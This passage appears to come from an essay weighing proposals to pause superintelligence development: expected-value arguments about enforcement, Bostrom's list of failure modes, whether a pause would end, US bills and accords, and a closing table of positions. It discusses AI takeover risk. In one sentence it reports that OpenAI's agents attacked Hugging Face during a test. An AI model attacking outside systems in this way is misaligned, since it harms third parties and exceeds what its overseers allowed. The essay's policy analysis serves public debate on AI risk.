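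Suppose that bombing a data centre would carry a 5 per cent risk of a nuclear war that killed half of humanity. The expected loss is 2.5 per cent of the people now alive. If only they count, the attack makes sense when the data centre has more than a 2.5 per cent chance of killing everyone. A longtermist would accept a much lower threshold, which would be 0.05 per cent if civilisation would eventually recover from 99 out of 100 such wars. Yudkowsky puts the chance of extinction far above either figure, but someone who shared his values and put it at one in 10,000 should oppose his proposal.

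Ideally, governments would never carry out the threat, because nobody would spend billions on a data centre they expected to lose. But threats sometimes fail, and governments would act on intelligence reports, which can be wrong. In 2003, intelligence agencies wrongly reported that Iraq had stocks of chemical and biological weapons.

More's broader objection is that only a worldwide authoritarian regime could prevent AGI. Some supporters of the 2025 statement deny this. In the discussion Mowshowitz describes, one pointed out that countries already ban technologies they consider unsafe, and do so without centralising power. Tristan Harris, who campaigns on the dangers of technology, noted that Xi Jinping had personally asked for an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. This is an encouraging sign that the two governments can talk, but it is weak evidence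 that a ban is feasible, because the promise requires neither side to give up much and neither can easily check whether the other is keeping it.

A pause might need only a few people to agree. Reed summarises an interview with an AI safety researcher who thinks fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could substantially slow development.

How intrusive enforcement must be depends largely on how long the restrictions last. A two-year pause might require inspections of large data centres, which are easy to spot and belong to a few companies and governments. An indefinite ban has to keep working after dangerous AI needs only a roomful of chips, and perhaps after it can run on a home computer. Yudkowsky and Soares would try to keep AI from becoming that efficient by stopping research on algorithms, which means forbidding people to publish certain ideas. More's fear is therefore much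 better founded about their treaty than about a short pause.

### Fourteen ways to fail

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Several could happen even without a pause. If governments ignored the warnings and no catastrophe followed, people might stop listening to those who gave them. Campaigners might alert rival countries to AI's strategic importance, or drive some of their own supporters to violence. AI companies might unite in self-defense and sideline their safety researchers. Politicians might respond with rules that add paperwork without reducing the real dangers.

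In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but AI companies did not pause. Mowshowitz did not sign it but was glad it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad, and says opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who raises the dangers of AI. Still, the damage wasn't permanent, since three years later more than 1,000 employees of those companies signed a letter about slowing down.

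Other failures on Bostrom's list result from weak enforcement. Development could go underground or move to less careful countries. A national security exemption could push AI into military hands, with less outside scrutiny and perhaps less competent safety work, and someone might use it to stage a coup. Treaty members might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating and go to war. Strict enforcement could prevent much of this, but the institutions it requires could make the world more totalitarian.

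Even a pause that everyone obeyed could do harm. If it came too early, people might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse another one when they needed it. It could cause a recession and leave people fighting over what they saw as a fixed supply of resources. It would also prolong the world's exposure to the dangers of existing AI, and to other dangers that better AI might have reduced. The pause might become permanent. If it did end, AI could advance suddenly, because chips and algorithms might have kept improving in the meantime.

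Bostrom calls these failures "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely they are, and some of them exclude each other. For example, the same pause can't both be too weak to stop work elsewhere and be strict enough to prevent superintelligence forever. He also mentions possible benefits of a failed campaign, such as more money for safety research. The list is a good reason to design a pause carefully, but it can't show that going ahead is safer, since one could easily list 14 ways in which going ahead might go wrong.

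In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026), a researcher who has led large surveys of AI experts, thinks people worry far too much about excessive regulation. She argues that getting the rules wrong will very often slow AI down by accident, but that the harm from this is minuscule compared with the harm from failing to stop dangerous AI. At least for someone who considers the danger large, this answers Bostrom's points about paperwork and delayed benefits, but not his points about secret programmes and military exemptions, because those could make the AI itself more dangerous.

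Grace also doubts that involving the public is very risky. Bostrom is more worried, because he thinks a moratorium designed by pragmatic officials would be easier to lift than one won by a mass movement that had made the idea of superintelligence shameful. But a pause may require public involvement. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) opens his account of a conversation between Kokotajlo and the economist Ege Erdil with the remark, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Kokotajlo put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent, and Erdil put it at about 20 per cent. They agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it expects to need a treaty.

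### Would a pause ever end?

In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause now would probably mean never having superintelligence. Wolajacy sees only two fundamental forces driving AI forward, Moore's law (the steady fall in the price of computing) and growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, so if a pause broke the momentum, investors would leave, restarting would be hard, and only Moore's law would remain. Wolajacy considers a future without superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

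Even if all of this is true, Moore's law alone would eventually give developers enough computing power for superintelligence. Suppose that superintelligence needs 1,000 times as much computing power as today's largest training runs, and that the amount a dollar buys doubles every two years. Developers will then have enough in 20 years if spending stays level, or in about 27 if it drops by 90% and never recovers.

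Those years of delay would be terrible for people alive today, since on Bostrom's figures between 39 and 49 per cent of them would die in that time. The delay would hardly matter to a longtermist. Wolajacy writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and Bostrom makes almost the same remark. This is true of everyone now living, but humanity could continue after they die.

Investors might not leave anyway. The researcher in Reed's summary thinks society could spend years learning to use existing models better, so companies could keep earning money from them while nobody trained new ones. It is hard to say how many investors would be satisfied with that, because many are paying for what they expect the next models to do.

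A better argument for wolajacy's conclusion is political. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date arrived, people might decide "not today". The decision-makers would usually be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting another decade would suit them. By the time they were old, younger people with their own reasons for delay would have replaced them.

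Grace, writing three weeks before wolajacy, said the fear of never restarting AI development felt "kind of crazy" to her. She compared it to meeting someone who is on fire and doesn't want you to put the fire out, in case they can never get warm again. She argued that if superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations are unlikely to forget about it. The American nuclear industry is a partial counterexample, since costs and regulation held it back for decades although nobody forgot how to build reactors. But the United States could use coal and gas instead, and it is hard to think of a substitute for a cure for ageing.

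An example shows how much the chance of a pause becoming permanent matters, without settling what that chance is. Suppose that launching superintelligence now would carry a 20 per cent risk of extinction and that a five-year pause would cut this to 5 per cent. A longtermist who thinks never building superintelligence would be as bad as extinction should accept the pause if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 16 per cent. Judged only by the life expectancy of people alive today, the limit is about 5 per cent. Someone who thinks humanity could have a good long future without superintelligence could accept a much higher chance.

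People who want a pause can lower that chance by deciding in advance how it will end. Kokotajlo's plan has a target date, and Christiano's has a condition that companies can work towards. A leading company's pause ends when its rivals catch up. The 2025 statement's condition for ending may never be met, and the treaty proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares has no planned end.

### What Washington is considering

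American politicians are discussing much milder measures. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These steps don't limit how fast anyone builds AI, but they could make a company more careful, and auditors might one day help to verify a pause.

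Members of Congress have also made three major proposals, none of which is yet law. According to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which is roughly when Bostrom would pause. However, requiring approval for releases would not by itself make training or testing safe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

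The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, combines ideas from people who otherwise disagree. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which More would dislike, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, the remedy he prefers. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, as some signatories of the employees' letter might want. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Christiano sees a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within 12 months.

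Governments can also slow AI without meaning to. Bostrom's examples are restrictions on exporting chips, taxes on data centres, and employment laws that make it harder to lay off workers. People usually argue about such measures on other grounds, but anyone with a view about the right pace for AI should consider this effect too.

### From premises to recommendations

Readers can easily credit people with policies they have never endorsed. Bostrom's 2003 argument about future generations seems to favour a long delay and his 2026 models often favour a short one, but he says the models do not imply any particular policy. When OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter, it committed to helping with the tools for a slowdown but left open when to use them. Soares signed the 2025 statement although he would have worded it differently, and most of the other signatories have never said they would support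 bombing a data centre.

| Premise | Recommendation | Endorsed or only implied |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence built with today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone | A worldwide ban by treaty, with no end date | Endorsed by Yudkowsky and Soares |
| AI can do most of the good we want while remaining a tool | Stop before AGI and build tools | Endorsed by Aguirre |
| Nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, and the public should have a say | Prohibit it until there is scientific consensus and public support | Endorsed by the signatories of the 2025 statement |
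| AI may soon improve faster than people can control it, but the right time to slow down is uncertain | Develop the means to slow it | Endorsed by 1,224 employees, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| A rival could steal a superintelligence before anyone had made it safe | Stop improving algorithms until companies are secure | Endorsed by Christiano |
| The United States and China can verify a deal, and alignment needs about a decade | Delay superintelligence until 2040 | Endorsed by Kokotajlo and his colleagues |
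| Future people count fully, and waiting makes AI safer | A long delay, if enforcing it does not spoil the future | Implied by Bostrom's 2003 argument |
| Only existing people count, and safety research goes fastest once AGI exists | Reach AGI quickly, then pause briefly | Implied by Bostrom's 2026 models, and offered as a possible upshot |
| Defence can beat attack without centralised power | Speed up protective technology, with a temporary cut in computing power as a last resort | Endorsed by Buterin |
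| Regulators do more harm than good, and courts can deal with the damage | Liability and insurance, with no AI regulator | Endorsed by More |
| A pause now would probably become permanent | Build superintelligence now | Endorsed by wolajacy |
| Delay kills people, and competition keeps AI safe enough | Few restrictions or none | Endorsed by Andreessen and other accelerationists |
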